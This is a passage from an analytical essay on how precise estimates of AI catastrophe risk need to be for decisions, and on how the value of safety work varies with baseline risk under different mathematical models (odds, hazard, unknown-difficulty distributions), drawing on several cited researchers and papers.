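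Bates wants funders to spend much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. In the contest version of the essay, Bates says it would be especially revealing to ask how likely it is that making AI safe will turn out to be easy. In the version quoted in the online forum question *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, Bates instead recommends asking whether people could stop an AI with substantial resources from taking over the world.

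Both questions are more useful than "what is p(doom)?" because their answers would favour some kinds of work over others. But Bates chose them by comparing the answers in low-risk and high-risk simulations, which mostly identifies the steps on which respondents disagree. This method can't show that a study could resolve the disagreement. If nobody can find out how hard the problem is until shortly before the dangerous systems arrive, the information may be very valuable but come too late to use.

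### How precise does p(doom) need to be?

A post discussed in the first section argues that knowing p(doom) is above 1% is enough to set priorities. Its pseudonymous writer, harsimony, challenged readers to name a project they would fund if p(doom) were between 1% and 10% but not if it were between 90% and 99%, or vice versa. Carl Shulman, a prioritisation researcher, replied that the estimates can even determine whether a policy helps or harms.

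Shulman cites Holden Karnofsky, a writer and philanthropist, who thinks much depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. If it is very hard, funders could put their money into persuading governments and companies to cooperate on slowing down. If it isn't, they might do better to help the most careful developers move faster. Work that is useful in one case could be harmful in the other.

For example, suppose a careful company could skip some safety tests to get ahead of a hostile government. Skipping them would lower the risk that this government uses AI to seize power permanently by two percentage points, but raise the risk that people lose control of AI by a fifth of its current level. If the risk of losing control is 1%, it rises by 0.2 points, so the total risk falls by 1.8 points. If it is 50%, it rises by ten points and the total rises by eight. The two effects cancel at 10%. A company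 that knows only that the risk of losing control is above 1% therefore can't tell whether skipping the tests would raise or lower the total risk.

Harsimony answered that in a perfect world, a 1% chance of extinction would make everyone very cautious, with no need for a narrower estimate. That would be true if caution had no dangers of its own, but in the racing example, holding back also carries a risk, so the company has to compare the two risks.

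Even so, as with the regulation considered earlier, the company only needs to know whether the risk is above or below a threshold, which here is 10%. *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?* calls for thresholds of this kind and criticizes Shulman for giving none. In its invented example, developers should race if p(doom) is below 2%, refuse if it is above 10%, and race only as a last resort in between. It also points out that when Carlsmith raised his estimate from about 5% to more than 10%, it was unclear whether any of his recommendations changed. The same revision would reverse the company's decision in the racing example.

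Extra precision is therefore valuable only when the plausible range includes a threshold at which the decision changes. If the company thinks the risk of losing control is equally likely to be 4% or 30%, the average is 17% and it should hold back. Learning that the true figure was 4% would change its mind and reduce the risk by 1.2 percentage points. There is an even chance of that, so the information would reduce the risk by 0.6 points on average. Narrowing a range of 30% to 90% would be worth nothing to this company, because it would hold back anyway.

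In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, the person who reposted the essay suggests that most people should give a range, because a figure more precise than their evidence supports doesn't help. A range is enough to make the decision if it lies entirely on one side of the threshold. If it crosses the threshold, the company still has to decide how likely each part of the range is, which means using the average again.

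Budgets are more sensitive to the probability of doom than yes-or-no decisions are. A programme that removes a tenth of the baseline risk saves 8 million lives in expectation if that risk is 1%, and 400 million if it is 50%. Harsimony may be right that the same projects would rank highest in both cases, but a funder would still want to know the baseline risk when deciding how many of them to pay for and what to give up elsewhere.

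## How does the value of the work change as the risk rises?

The last example assumed that a programme removes a tenth of the baseline risk, however large that risk is. The programme is then worth fifty times as much at a risk of 50% as at 1%, and almost twice as much at 99% as at 50%. Under other assumptions about what the work does, its value is highest at intermediate risks and falls almost to nothing at 99%.

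Let $p$ be the baseline risk of doom and $s = 1-p$ the baseline chance of survival. If the work raises the chance of survival to $s'$, the difference it makes is $s'-s$.

### Four assumptions about what work does

Suppose the work removes a fraction $k$ of the risk. The new risk is $(1-k)p$, so the gain is

$$s'-s = kp$$

and it grows in proportion to the risk. This fits a world with several independent routes to survival, like the one that Cappelen and colleagues describe, where doom requires every route to fail. Raising the chance of successful oversight from 40% to 50% cuts its chance of failure from 60% to 50%. That removes a sixth of the risk, whatever the chances of the other routes. Hazem's career estimate, in which each doubling of research removes 5% of the risk, also takes this form.

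If survival instead requires several safeguards all to hold, improving one of them raises the chance of survival by a fixed fraction. Strengthening a safeguard from 60% to 66% multiplies the overall chance of survival by 1.1, however reliable the others are. The gain is now proportional to survival:

$$s'-s = ks$$

This rule can't hold at low risk, because the chance of survival would rise above 100%. It requires a baseline risk of at least $k/(1+k)$, which is about 9.1% for a 10% improvement. At a risk of 1%, the work would have to raise the chance of survival from 99% to 108.9%. If the safeguards have a 99% chance of all holding, each one must have at least a 99% chance of holding, so none can improve by a tenth.

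The work might also multiply the odds of survival, $s/p$, by $1+k$. Converting the new odds back into a probability gives

$$s'=\frac{(1+k)s}{p+(1+k)s}=\frac{(1+k)s}{1+ks},\qquad s'-s=\frac{k\,p\,s}{1+ks}$$

For a small improvement this is roughly $kps$, which is largest when $p$ and $s$ are both 50%.

The fourth possibility suits a danger that people face again and again. In each short period there is some small chance of doom, given that it hasn't happened yet. Adding up these chances gives the accumulated hazard, $H$, and the chance of surviving all the periods is $s=e^{-H}$. A 50% risk corresponds to a hazard of 0.69 and a 99% risk to a hazard of 4.6. (Hazard can exceed 1 because it isn't a probability.) Work that makes every period less dangerous by the same fraction $k$ leaves a hazard of $(1-k)H$, so

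$$s'=e^{-(1-k)H}=s^{1-k},\qquad s'-s=s^{1-k}-s\approx -k\,s\ln s$$

The approximation is largest when $\ln s=-1$. Survival is then $1/e$, or about 37%, and the risk is about 63%.

Here is what a 10% improvement of each kind gains, in percentage points:

| Baseline risk | Risk falls by a tenth | Survival rises by a tenth | Odds of survival rise by a tenth | Hazard falls by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
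| 1% | 0.1 | impossible | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 1 | 9 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 9 | 1 | 0.89 | 2.6 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.58 |

Numbers can be compared within a column but not across a row, because a programme that can cut the risk by a tenth may be unable to raise the odds of survival by a tenth. The hundred-person programme from the first section allows a comparison across columns. It lowers the risk from 50% to 49%, which saves 80 million lives in expectation. At a baseline risk of 90%, it would save 144 million lives if it removed the same fraction of the risk, 54 million if it removed the same fraction of the hazard, 29 million if it multiplied the odds of survival by the same factor, and 16 million if it raised the probability of survival by the same fraction.

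The choice of column matters little when the risk is low. Excluding the impossible case, the other three columns are nearly equal at 1% and differ by less than a fifth at 10%, so someone whose baseline is a few per cent can use $kp$. At a baseline of 99%, the values differ a hundredfold, from 0.10 to 9.9 points.

The figure of 9.9 points is hard to believe as a general rule. It means raising the chance of survival from 1% to 10.9%, so one programme would contribute about ten times as much as everything else that might save humanity. That could happen if the programme opened a separate route, such as an international ban in a world where technical research is hopeless. But whatever makes all the other routes likely to fail may well block the new one too. Grossi raised the same doubt about multiplying the probabilities of the four survival routes.

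The previous section showed that the average risk is enough for the $kp$ formula, but it is not enough for the odds and hazard formulas, because they are not linear in the risk. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, which averages to 50%. Raising the odds of survival by a tenth then increases the expected chance of survival by just under 0.1 percentage points, while putting the 50% average into the odds formula would give 2.4.

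### Two cuts of nine points

As the first section showed, cutting p(doom) from 10% to 1% is worth as much as cutting it from 99% to 90%, although the first cut multiplies the chance of survival by 1.1 and the second by 10. Both cuts multiply the odds of survival by 11, from 9 to 99 in the first case and from 1/99 to 1/9 in the second. If work multiplies the odds, the two cuts therefore take the same amount of work. If work reduces hazard, the first cut is much harder, because it requires removing about 90% of the hazard, while the second requires removing half.

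### The logistic success curve

If every unit of work multiplies the odds of survival by the same factor, a graph of survival against work is an S-shaped curve called a logistic curve. Each unit adds the same amount to $x=\ln(s/p)$, and

$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},\qquad \frac{ds}{dx}=s(1-s)=ps$$

The curve is steepest at 50% and almost flat at both ends.

AI safety researchers know the idea from *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In it, Amber has invested in a startup that is building drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. She worries that the founder isn't thinking about how someone might trick the drones into giving away money. She asks Coral, a security expert, to give him some tips, because she thinks raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be worth a lot.

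Coral replies that effort doesn't add percentage points like that. She puts the odds against the founder's success at 1,000,000 to 1. Tactful advice might improve his chances fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but they would still round to 0.0%. But if a project had a 15% chance of success, it could make a lot of sense to look for ways to raise that to 30% or 80%.

The fivefold improvement gains the drone project about 0.0004 percentage points. Multiplying the odds of the 15% project by five would raise it to 47%, a gain of 32 points, or about 80,000 times as much. Coral's targets for that project require very different amounts of work, since reaching 30% means multiplying the odds by 2.4 and reaching 80% means multiplying them by 23.

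The drone project doesn't show, though, that we should count odds rather than probability, because when success is this unlikely, multiplying either by five gives practically the same result. The results differ for the 15% project, which would reach 47% if its odds were multiplied by five and 75% if its probability were. The dialogue also deals only with the bottom of the curve. The top is equally flat, so someone who puts the odds of survival at a million to one in favour should expect as little from extra work as Coral does.

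Whether the curve is discouraging depends on where humanity is on it. *Success without dignity*, an essay about avoiding a takeover by AI, argues that we aren't stuck at the bottom and that the outcome could go many ways, a situation in which extra effort does the most good. The essay presents this as a reason to work harder and doesn't claim that things will turn out fine.

Coral's starting odds are also open to question. In the online discussion of *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, one reader asks whether she could make a million predictions like this and be wrong only once. The reader would rather trust a security expert who allowed for errors in their own model. If there is even a 1% chance that Coral has misjudged the founder and the project's chance of success is really 15%, the fivefold improvement gains about 0.32 percentage points in expectation. That is 800 times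 her figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that she is wrong.

### What supports counting in odds?

The dialogue gives no evidence for the curve. Coral says only that success probabilities often follow a curve like this. Uncertainty about how hard a problem is can produce a similar shape, as the next section explains. There are two other places to look for support.

In the economic theory of contests, rivals spend effort to win a prize. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (2025) starts from two conditions. First, more effort must always raise a contestant's chance of winning, unless that contestant is already certain to win. Second, a contestant's chance of winning must equal the chance that the winner comes from a smaller group that includes them, multiplied by their chance in a contest within that group. Both conditions hold only if each contestant's chance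 equals their share of the total "impact", where impact is some increasing function of effort.

Now treat survival as a contest between safety work, with impact $f_S$, and whatever is pushing towards doom, with impact $f_D$. Then

$$s=\frac{f_S}{f_S+f_D},\qquad \frac{s}{p}=\frac{f_S}{f_D}$$

and a tenth more impact on the safety side raises the odds of survival by a tenth, however strong the danger is.

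This is weaker support than it looks. The theorem lets impact be any increasing function of effort, so a given amount of work need not add a tenth to the impact. If impact is proportional to the number of researchers, one more adds 10% to a team of ten but 1% to a team of a hundred. The two-step condition also places no restriction on a contest between only two sides, because the only smaller groups have one member, who is sure to win. To get the formula from the theorem, one would need at least three contestants, perhaps safety work and several separate dangers. One would also need a reason to think that they satisfy the condition, and nothing about AI obviously provides one.

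Models of AI development sometimes assume the odds form directly. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study developers who race to build a dangerous system and divide their computing power between performance and safety. In their model, a developer's odds of not causing a disaster are

$$\text{odds}=A\,X^{\alpha}\,Q^{-\theta}$$

where $X$ is the computing power spent on safety, $Q$ is the system's performance, and $A$, $\alpha$ and $\theta$ are constants. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, doubling the computing power spent on safety multiplies the odds by about 1.4, whether the developer started at 1% or 99%. A positive $\theta$ means that more capable systems are harder to make safe. A developer who doubles spending on both performance and safety can then end up with worse odds than before.

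Jensen and colleagues cite several experiments in which performance grows with computing power in this way. They acknowledge that far less research exists on safety, and cite only two papers that found the same pattern on some safety benchmarks. A benchmark score measures how well a present-day model behaves in a test. Nobody knows how to convert such scores into odds of avoiding a disaster, so the evidence doesn't show that those odds follow the same pattern.

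Even if work multiplies each developer's odds, it may not multiply humanity's by the same factor. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, so survival requires all of them to avoid one. Suppose there are two developers and each has a 50% chance of avoiding disaster. The overall chance is 25%, or odds of one to three. Doubling one developer's odds raises its chance to 67% and the overall chance to 33%, or odds of one to two, so the overall odds rise by only half.

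The logistic curve is therefore useful mostly because it never produces a probability above 100% and makes large gains hard to achieve at both extremes. The hazard formula has the same advantages, but under it the value of the work peaks at a higher risk, 63%.

### A model in which safety research reduces hazard

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Gan (2026), uses the hazard form. It models an AI company over 18 months, from when AI can automate coding to when AI surpasses the top human experts. The catastrophe is that humans permanently lose control over AI. At full speed, the company uses 50% of its computing power to make AI more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers.

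Two kinds of danger add to the hazard. One builds up with every month a system of a given capability is in use, because the system has repeated chances to do harm. The other comes from each increase in capability, however slowly the company makes it. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both kinds by the same proportion from then on. A stock of knowledge $S$ multiplies the hazard at each moment by $e^{-S}$, so adding about 0.69 to the stock halves all later hazard. Knowledge is therefore worth more the earlier it is gained.

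Gan looks for the best way to spend more on safety at the expense of customers, who may lose services worth at most 11.5% of what they would otherwise get during the 18 months. In the best programme found, safety research starts with more than a third of the computing power and drops back to 5% by the time AI is halfway to the final level of capability. The programme lowers a 75% risk to 51%, and a 25% risk to 14%. With the paper's results for other baselines, it is possible to see which of the four formulas fits:

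| Baseline risk | Risk with the programme | Fall in points | Fraction of risk removed | Odds of survival multiplied by | Fraction of hazard removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.61% | 2.4 | 48% | 2.0 | 48% |
| 10% | 5.28% | 4.7 | 47% | 2.0 | 49% |
| 25% | 13.76% | 11.2 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% |
| 60% | 37.60% | 22.4 | 37% | 2.5 | 49% |
| 75% | 51.01% | 24.0 | 32% | 2.9 | 49% |
| 90% | 69.43% | 20.6 | 23% | 4.0 | 49% |

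Only the last column is constant, at about 48.5% before rounding. The fall in percentage points is largest when the initial risk is near 75%. For small improvements the peak is at 63%, but this programme removes almost half the hazard, which moves the peak higher.

The constant 48.5% follows from how Gan built the model, so it isn't evidence about the real world. Gan changes the baseline risk by multiplying all the hazard by a common factor, so a programme that removes 48.5% of the original hazard also removes 48.5% of the rescaled hazard. The paper's numerical checks test the calculations, and Gan says they don't validate the assumed hazard or the assumed productivity of safety research.

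That productivity comes from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the risk at 75% at full speed and 40% under stricter safety rules. Gan treats the lower figure as the effect of a 12-month pause, which would mean that the pause removes 63% of the hazard. Gan assumes the same percentage reduction in hazard for a baseline risk of 25%, which lowers the risk to about 10%. Gan could equally have assumed that the pause multiplies the odds of survival by 4.5 in both cases, which also takes 75% to 40% but would lower the 25% risk to 7%. We can't tell from the judgement about the 75% case which assumption is right.

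Other results in the paper show that even in this model, safety work doesn't always remove the same fraction of the hazard. Here Gan keeps the underlying dangers the same and varies how much knowledge safety research produces. The company raises its safety share from 5% to a constant 14.5%, again at its customers' expense.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk at full speed | Risk with more safety research | Fall in points | Fraction of hazard removed |
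|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the standard value | 51.11% | 30.71% | 20.4 | 49% |
| Standard value | 75.00% | 58.05% | 17.0 | 37% |
| Half | 93.54% | 88.38% | 5.2 | 21% |
| A quarter | 97.92% | 96.75% | 1.2 | 12% |

In these cases the risk is high because safety research achieves little, so both the company's existing research and any it adds give less protection. If the extra research still removed 37% of the hazard at a baseline of 98%, it would lower the risk by nearly seven points. At a quarter of the standard productivity, it lowers the risk by only 1.2 points. Two people who agree that the baseline is 98% could therefore disagree almost sixfold about the value of the same programme, if one attributes the risk to unusually great dangers and the other to unusually weak research.

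## When does a moderate credence justify more work than an extreme one?

How much a person should expect from a programme depends on how they split their credence among easy, contested and doomed worlds. Suppose that in a contested world humanity has a 50% chance of survival by default, which a certain programme would raise to 52%. Here are four people who accept this but give the three worlds different credences:

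| | Easy | Contested | Doomed | p(doom) | Difference made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 94% | 5% | 1% | 3.5% | 0.1 points |
| Moderate | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 1 point |
| Pessimist | 1% | 5% | 94% | 96.5% | 0.1 points |
| Polarised | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The moderate's p(doom) is 50%, which is the 25% credence in a doomed world plus half of the 50% credence in a contested one. The programme raises the chance of survival by two percentage points in a contested world, so the moderate expects it to add one point overall, or 80 million of 8 billion lives. That matches the hundred-person programme from the first section. The optimist and the pessimist each expect a tenth as much. The polarised person has the same p(doom) as the moderate but expects no gain, as Ben did.

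In general, let $c$ and $d$ be the credences in contested and doomed worlds, $r$ the risk in a contested world and $g$ what the programme gains there. Then

$$p(\text{doom}) = d + c\,r,\qquad \text{difference made} = c\,g$$

When $r$ is 50%, half of any credence in contested worlds counts towards doom and the other half towards survival. So $c$ can't be more than twice p(doom), or more than twice the chance of survival. A p(doom) of 3.5% or 96.5% therefore limits $c$ to 7% and the difference made to 0.14 points. A p(doom) of 50% sets no limit on $c$, so the difference made could be anything from zero to two points, depending on how much of the 50% comes from contested worlds.

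### The cost of not knowing which world it is

Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) uses a campaign to get a bill through a city council to illustrate the contrast. In one version, the council members are undecided. In the other, the mayor has already decided and most members will follow, but the campaigners don't know what the mayor decided. The bill has even odds of passing in both versions, but lobbying the members looks much more promising in the first.

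The essay, from a research organisation that studies how to improve the long-term future, then turns this into a formula. It applies the odds formula from the previous section with the same $k$ in every world, so a small effort gains about $k\,r(1-r)$ where the risk is $r$. Averaging over a person's uncertainty about $r$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[k\,r(1-r)] = k\big[\bar r(1-\bar r)-\mathrm{Var}(r)\big]$$

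where $\bar r$ is the average risk, in other words p(doom), and $\mathrm{Var}(r)$ is the variance, a measure of how widely the possible risks are spread. For a given p(doom), a wider spread always lowers the expected gain.

Setting $k$ to 8%, which gives a gain of two percentage points when the risk is 50%, reproduces the table above. The moderate's possible risks have a variance of 0.125, so the expected gain is 8% × (0.25 − 0.125), or one point. The polarised person's possible risks have a variance of 0.25, so the expected gain is zero. Someone certain that the risk was 50% would have no variance to subtract and would expect a gain of two points.

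Forethought starts from the Jeffreys prior, a standard distribution for someone who knows almost nothing about a probability. It is U-shaped, with more credence near 0% and 100% than near 50%. Its variance is also 0.125, so complete ignorance of this kind halves the gain. Forethought's essay is mainly about whether a surviving civilisation goes on to achieve a mostly great future, and for that question the spread reduces the gain by about 60%. Forethought guesses that the reduction is smaller for survival itself, because we know more about it. For example, near misses with nuclear weapons suggest that survival was never guaranteed.

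A loss of half is surprisingly mild, and small compared with the disagreements about what safety work can achieve. The polarised person loses nearly everything, but only by ruling out almost every intermediate risk. People often say of AI, "It could go either way and I have no idea which", but they are seldom that confident that nothing in between is possible.

### A threshold of unknown difficulty

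Even a precise forecast can be a poor guide to the value of extra effort. Suppose an election campaign can bring 1,000 more supporters to the polls. That changes the result only if the candidate would otherwise lose by fewer than 1,000 votes (ignoring ties). If every margin from 20,000 votes behind to 20,000 ahead is equally likely, the candidate has a 50% chance of winning, and the extra supporters raise it by 1,000/40,000, or 2.5 percentage points. If instead everyone expects a landslide of over 200,000 votes but can't tell for whom, the forecast is still 50%, but the extra supporters add nothing.

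Now suppose the candidate is well ahead, with every margin from 1,000 votes behind to 39,000 ahead equally likely. The chance of winning is already 97.5%, but the extra supporters add another 2.5 percentage points. The value of the effort depends on how likely the candidate is to lose narrowly without it, so a close forecast is neither necessary nor sufficient for the effort to be worthwhile.

The same model works for safety. Suppose humanity averts doom if the total effort before dangerous AI arrives, $z$, is at least as great as some unknown difficulty, $D$, and fails otherwise. Let $F(z)$ be the probability that $D$ is no greater than $z$. Then

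$$p(\text{doom})=1-F(z),\qquad \text{gain from extra effort }\Delta = F(z+\Delta)-F(z)\approx f(z)\,\Delta$$

where $f$ is the probability density, which measures how much probability is packed into a small range of difficulty. On a graph of $f$, p(doom) is the area to the right of the present level of effort. The marginal value of the work is the height of the curve at that level, multiplied by the stake. Knowing the area doesn't tell you the height.

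In this model, whether a possible world is saved depends only on whether the level of effort meets that world's threshold, not on luck. More work has value because it would save the worlds that fall just short. Even if facts we don't know already settle what will happen at the present level of effort, more effort could still change the outcome.

### When difficulty could be almost anything

Cotton-Barratt, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out what this model implies in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He considered one-off problems such as building an economical fusion reactor, proving Goldbach's conjecture or writing down a concrete description of human values. Nobody can estimate the difficulty of these even to the nearest factor of ten, whereas we could estimate fairly well what it would take to give every child a laptop. Roughly, he counts a problem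 as this kind if no tenfold range of difficulty deserves more than a 30% credence.

For these problems he suggests a simple approximation, that difficulty is equally likely to fall in any doubling between a lowest plausible value $x$ and a highest plausible value $y$. The chance of success with total effort $z$ is then

$$F(z)=\frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}$$

If the range runs from 1 unit to 10,000, it contains about 13.3 doublings, so each doubling of effort buys 100/13.3, or about 7.5 percentage points:

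| Total effort | p(doom) | Gain from doubling the effort | Gain from one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 75% | 7.5 points | 1.03 points |
| 100 units | 50% | 7.5 points | 0.11 points |
| 1,000 units | 25% | 7.5 points | 0.011 points |

A doubling is no more valuable at a moderate p(doom) than at an extreme one. A unit of effort is most valuable where p(doom) is highest, but only because a doubling there takes just ten units.

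This compares one problem at different levels of effort. Two people assessing AI safety today see the same effort but disagree about the difficulty, so a fairer comparison holds effort at 100 units. Someone who thinks the difficulty lies between 10 and 100,000 units has a p(doom) of 75%, and someone who thinks it lies between 0.1 and 1,000 has a p(doom) of 25%. Both should expect doubling the effort to lower p(doom) by 7.5 points and one more unit to lower it by 0.11 points, the same as someone whose p(doom) is 50%.

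The gain from doubling effort shrinks only near the easy end, since at a p(doom) of 1% there is just one percentage point of risk left to remove. At 99%, where effort is barely inside the plausible range, the next doubling still reduces risk by the full 7.5 points. Under the logistic curve described earlier, a gain that large would be almost impossible there.

Suppose the field keeps its roughly 1,100 workers until dangerous AI arrives, and their work makes up nearly all the effort that counts. A hundred more people would raise the total effort by about 9% and the chance of survival by 0.9 percentage points. If the field grows tenfold, the same hundred people would add only about 0.1 points. The width of the range is also an assumption, so these figures can't confirm the one-point gain the moderate expects, but they show what would have to be true to get it.

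Considering a wide range of difficulties also guards against overestimating how much a push would matter. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) describes people who argue that the world isn't on track to solve a problem but that a concentrated push would solve it, so almost everything is at stake in the push. Suppose the world will put in 100 units of effort, the best guess of the difficulty is 120 and the push would add 30. If the difficulty is certain to be 120, the push turns failure into success. If the difficulty is instead distributed log-uniformly from 1 to 10,000, the push adds $\ln(1.3)/\ln(10{,}000)$, or about 2.8 percentage points, to the chance of success. The post recommends a "moderate fatalism", in which people accept that they probably won't make the difference but still find the small chance worth the effort.

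Cotton-Barratt replied under the post that a single best guess can also mislead in the other direction. Someone whose best guess of the difficulty is 500 units would see no point in raising effort from 100 to 130, although doing so still adds 2.8 points if the difficulty is as uncertain as before. A pessimist who thinks we'd need five times the effort we're going to get therefore has a reason to give up only if they are confident about the factor of five.

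### Hard or impossible?

The even spread assumes that the problem is soluble somewhere within the range. In a sequel, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt separates the chance that a problem is soluble from how hard it might be. Extra work is close to worthless on a perpetual motion machine, which is probably impossible, or on sending people to other stars, which is certain to take far more effort than anyone will spend soon. But if a problem might be easy, the possibility that it is instead extremely hard rarely lowers the value of work by more than a factor of about ten, because each extra order of magnitude of difficulty adds only a few doublings to the range.

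Two people with a p(doom) of 96.5% can therefore put very different values on doubling the effort, depending on why they are pessimistic. Suppose one is 93% sure that the problem is insoluble, and otherwise assumes that the effort needed to solve it falls within the usual range of 1 to 10,000 units, with effort now at 100. Doubling the effort would lower this person's p(doom) by 7% of 7.5 percentage points, or about 0.5 points. The other is sure that the problem is soluble within that range but thinks that only 1.4 units of the effort so far count. Doubling that would lower p(doom) by the full 7.5 points.

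It is unclear which kind of pessimism the evidence supports. In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022), Thomas Kwa argues that people are too quick to dismiss problems as intractable. If doubling the effort on a typical problem has a 10% chance of solving it, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, for the same chance. Kwa thinks that with a thousand times the resources, humanity would have far better than a 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars or proving the Riemann hypothesis.

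He makes an exception for problems that nobody knows how to attack, such as teleportation. One reader pointed out that AI may be this kind of problem. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has said that the institute sees no promising way to attack the core problem. Another reader estimated that researchers had already spent at least 100,000 hours on the technical side without agreeing on a solution, which is some evidence that the problem is hard.

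In the model, past failure makes further work look more valuable, but only because success is still guaranteed by 10,000 units. If people have spent 100 units and can tell that they haven't succeeded, the difficulty must lie between 100 and 10,000, and each further doubling adds 15 percentage points to the chance of success instead of 7.5. Someone who gave equal credence to "soluble within the range" and "insoluble" before starting should now give 33% to the former, since failure has ruled out half of the soluble cases. The next doubling is worth a third of 15 points, or five, up from 3.75 at the start. Failure has to be much stronger evidence of insolubility than this, for instance by exposing a fundamental obstacle, before it becomes a reason to stop.

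### When the middle wins

Often people do know something about how much effort a problem needs. A reader of Kwa's post gives the example of developing a COVID vaccine and distributing it to billions of people. Raising spending from \$1 million to \$2 million would never have been enough, while raising it from \$100 billion to \$200 billion might well have been. Cotton-Barratt mentions a similar case, in which part of a task is routine and takes a known 1,000 units of effort, so any lower total must fail. This kind of knowledge concentrates the probability around certain levels of difficulty, and effort within that range achieves much more than effort below or above it.

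The rule that each doubling of effort multiplies the odds of survival by a fixed factor corresponds to one such bunched distribution. If $m$ is the median difficulty and $\beta$ is a positive constant, set

$$\frac{F(z)}{1-F(z)}=\left(\frac{z}{m}\right)^{\beta}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad F(z)=\frac{z^{\beta}}{z^{\beta}+m^{\beta}}$$

Doubling $z$ multiplies the odds by $2^{\beta}$. $F$ is a log-logistic distribution. On a scale where every doubling takes up the same width, its density is a symmetrical hump that peaks at $m$, where p(doom) is 50%. A larger $\beta$ makes the hump narrower.

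With $\beta=1$, a doubling of effort doubles the odds, and about 52% of the probability lies in the tenfold range around the median. By Cotton-Barratt's test, that is too confident for a problem of unknown difficulty. The narrowest hump that passes his test has a $\beta$ of about 0.54, so that a doubling multiplies the odds by 1.45. Here is what a doubling buys, in percentage points, with the even spread for comparison:

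| p(doom) before | Even spread, 1 to 10,000 | Wide hump (odds × 1.45) | Narrow hump (odds × 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 7.5 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 7.6 | 15.0 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 9.2 | 16.7 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 6.3 | 10.7 |
| 10% | 7.5 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Between 25% and 75%, the even spread and the wide hump give similar answers, so someone at 50% has little reason to do more than someone at 30%. The two diverge at the extremes. At 99%, a doubling is worth about seventeen times as much on the even spread as on the wide hump, so whether someone nearly certain of doom should work on safety depends almost entirely on which of the two is right.

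In another case, the highest risk justifies the most work. Cotton-Barratt finds that if people know nothing about the scale of a problem except that the effort so far has failed, its difficulty follows a Pareto distribution. Each further doubling of effort is then less likely to be the one that solves the problem, but the probability never reaches zero. Every doubling removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, so it achieves the largest reduction when the risk is highest. Hazem's assumption of 5% per doubling has this form.

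Some evidence about the true shape comes from *The law of logarithmic returns*, in which Cotton-Barratt collects evidence that progress in whole fields slows as the even spread would predict. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher found that science produced first-rate discoveries at a steady rate while its resources grew exponentially, and approvals of new drugs in the United States show the same pattern. But a field solves many problems, some easy and some hard, so its total output can grow smoothly even if researchers know fairly well how hard each problem is. Averting doom may be more like a single problem. Kwa cites a closer parallel from mathematics, where mathematicians prove a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year although their numbers have grown exponentially. This parallel is also imperfect, because mathematicians choose conjectures they hope to be able to prove,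 whereas nobody chose the problem of AI safety for its tractability.

Cotton-Barratt expects a person's real distribution to be a smooth curve, probably with a single peak. He uses the even spread as an approximation because it is easy to calculate with and rarely wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range. The distribution he expects is closer to the wide hump than to the even spread, so the middle probably has some advantage over the extremes but very little over its neighbours. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), he applies the model to AI and cautions that the assumption of logarithmic returns was "doing quite a bit of work".

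### The argument, one premise at a time

The argument that the moderate should support more safety work than the optimist or the pessimist requires five premises, each of which is open to challenge.

1. Work is worth the difference it makes multiplied by the stake, and the stake is the same whatever one's credences. The stake might instead depend on the risk, for example if a civilisation that barely survives AI has poor prospects anyway. A later section deals with this.

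2. Work makes a difference only in contested worlds. That is true by definition, but as the choice between research and a campaign showed, a world can be doomed for one kind of work and contested for another. If a treaty could save half of the worlds that the pessimist considers doomed, the pessimist's credence in contested worlds is 52% for work on a treaty. A pessimist about research can be a moderate about treaties.

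3. An extreme p(doom) leaves little room for contested worlds. The limit of 7% calculated above holds only if such worlds are evenly balanced. If the risk in a contested world is 10%, a person with a p(doom) of 3.5% can give contested worlds a credence of up to 35%. But there is also less to gain in such a world. If the programme multiplies the odds of survival by the same factor there as elsewhere, it adds about 0.7 points instead of two. The most the optimist could then expect is about 0.25 points, still only a quarter of what the moderate expects.

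4. People with a middling p(doom) give contested worlds a good deal of credence. The polarised person doesn't. To find out which sort of person one is, it helps to ask how likely survival would be with twice the expected effort and with half of it. Someone who answers 50% both times is polarised, whatever they call themselves.

5. A programme achieves as much in a contested world as the moderate thinks, whoever turns out to be right about the credences. Forethought acknowledges that its formula needs an assumption like this, since $k$ might vary with the risk. In Gan's model, for example, extra research achieved much less when weak research was the cause of the high risk. An optimist may expect AI companies to fix whatever is fixable for commercial reasons, leaving little for the programme to add. But pessimism can also come from the belief that hardly anyone is working on the problem, in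 which case each new person counts for more.

The fifth premise seems the weakest, because people's reasons for their p(doom) usually also affect how much they should expect the work to achieve. The argument is strongest when people agree about what a programme can do in a contested world and disagree only about how likely such a world is.

### Extreme credences and large stakes

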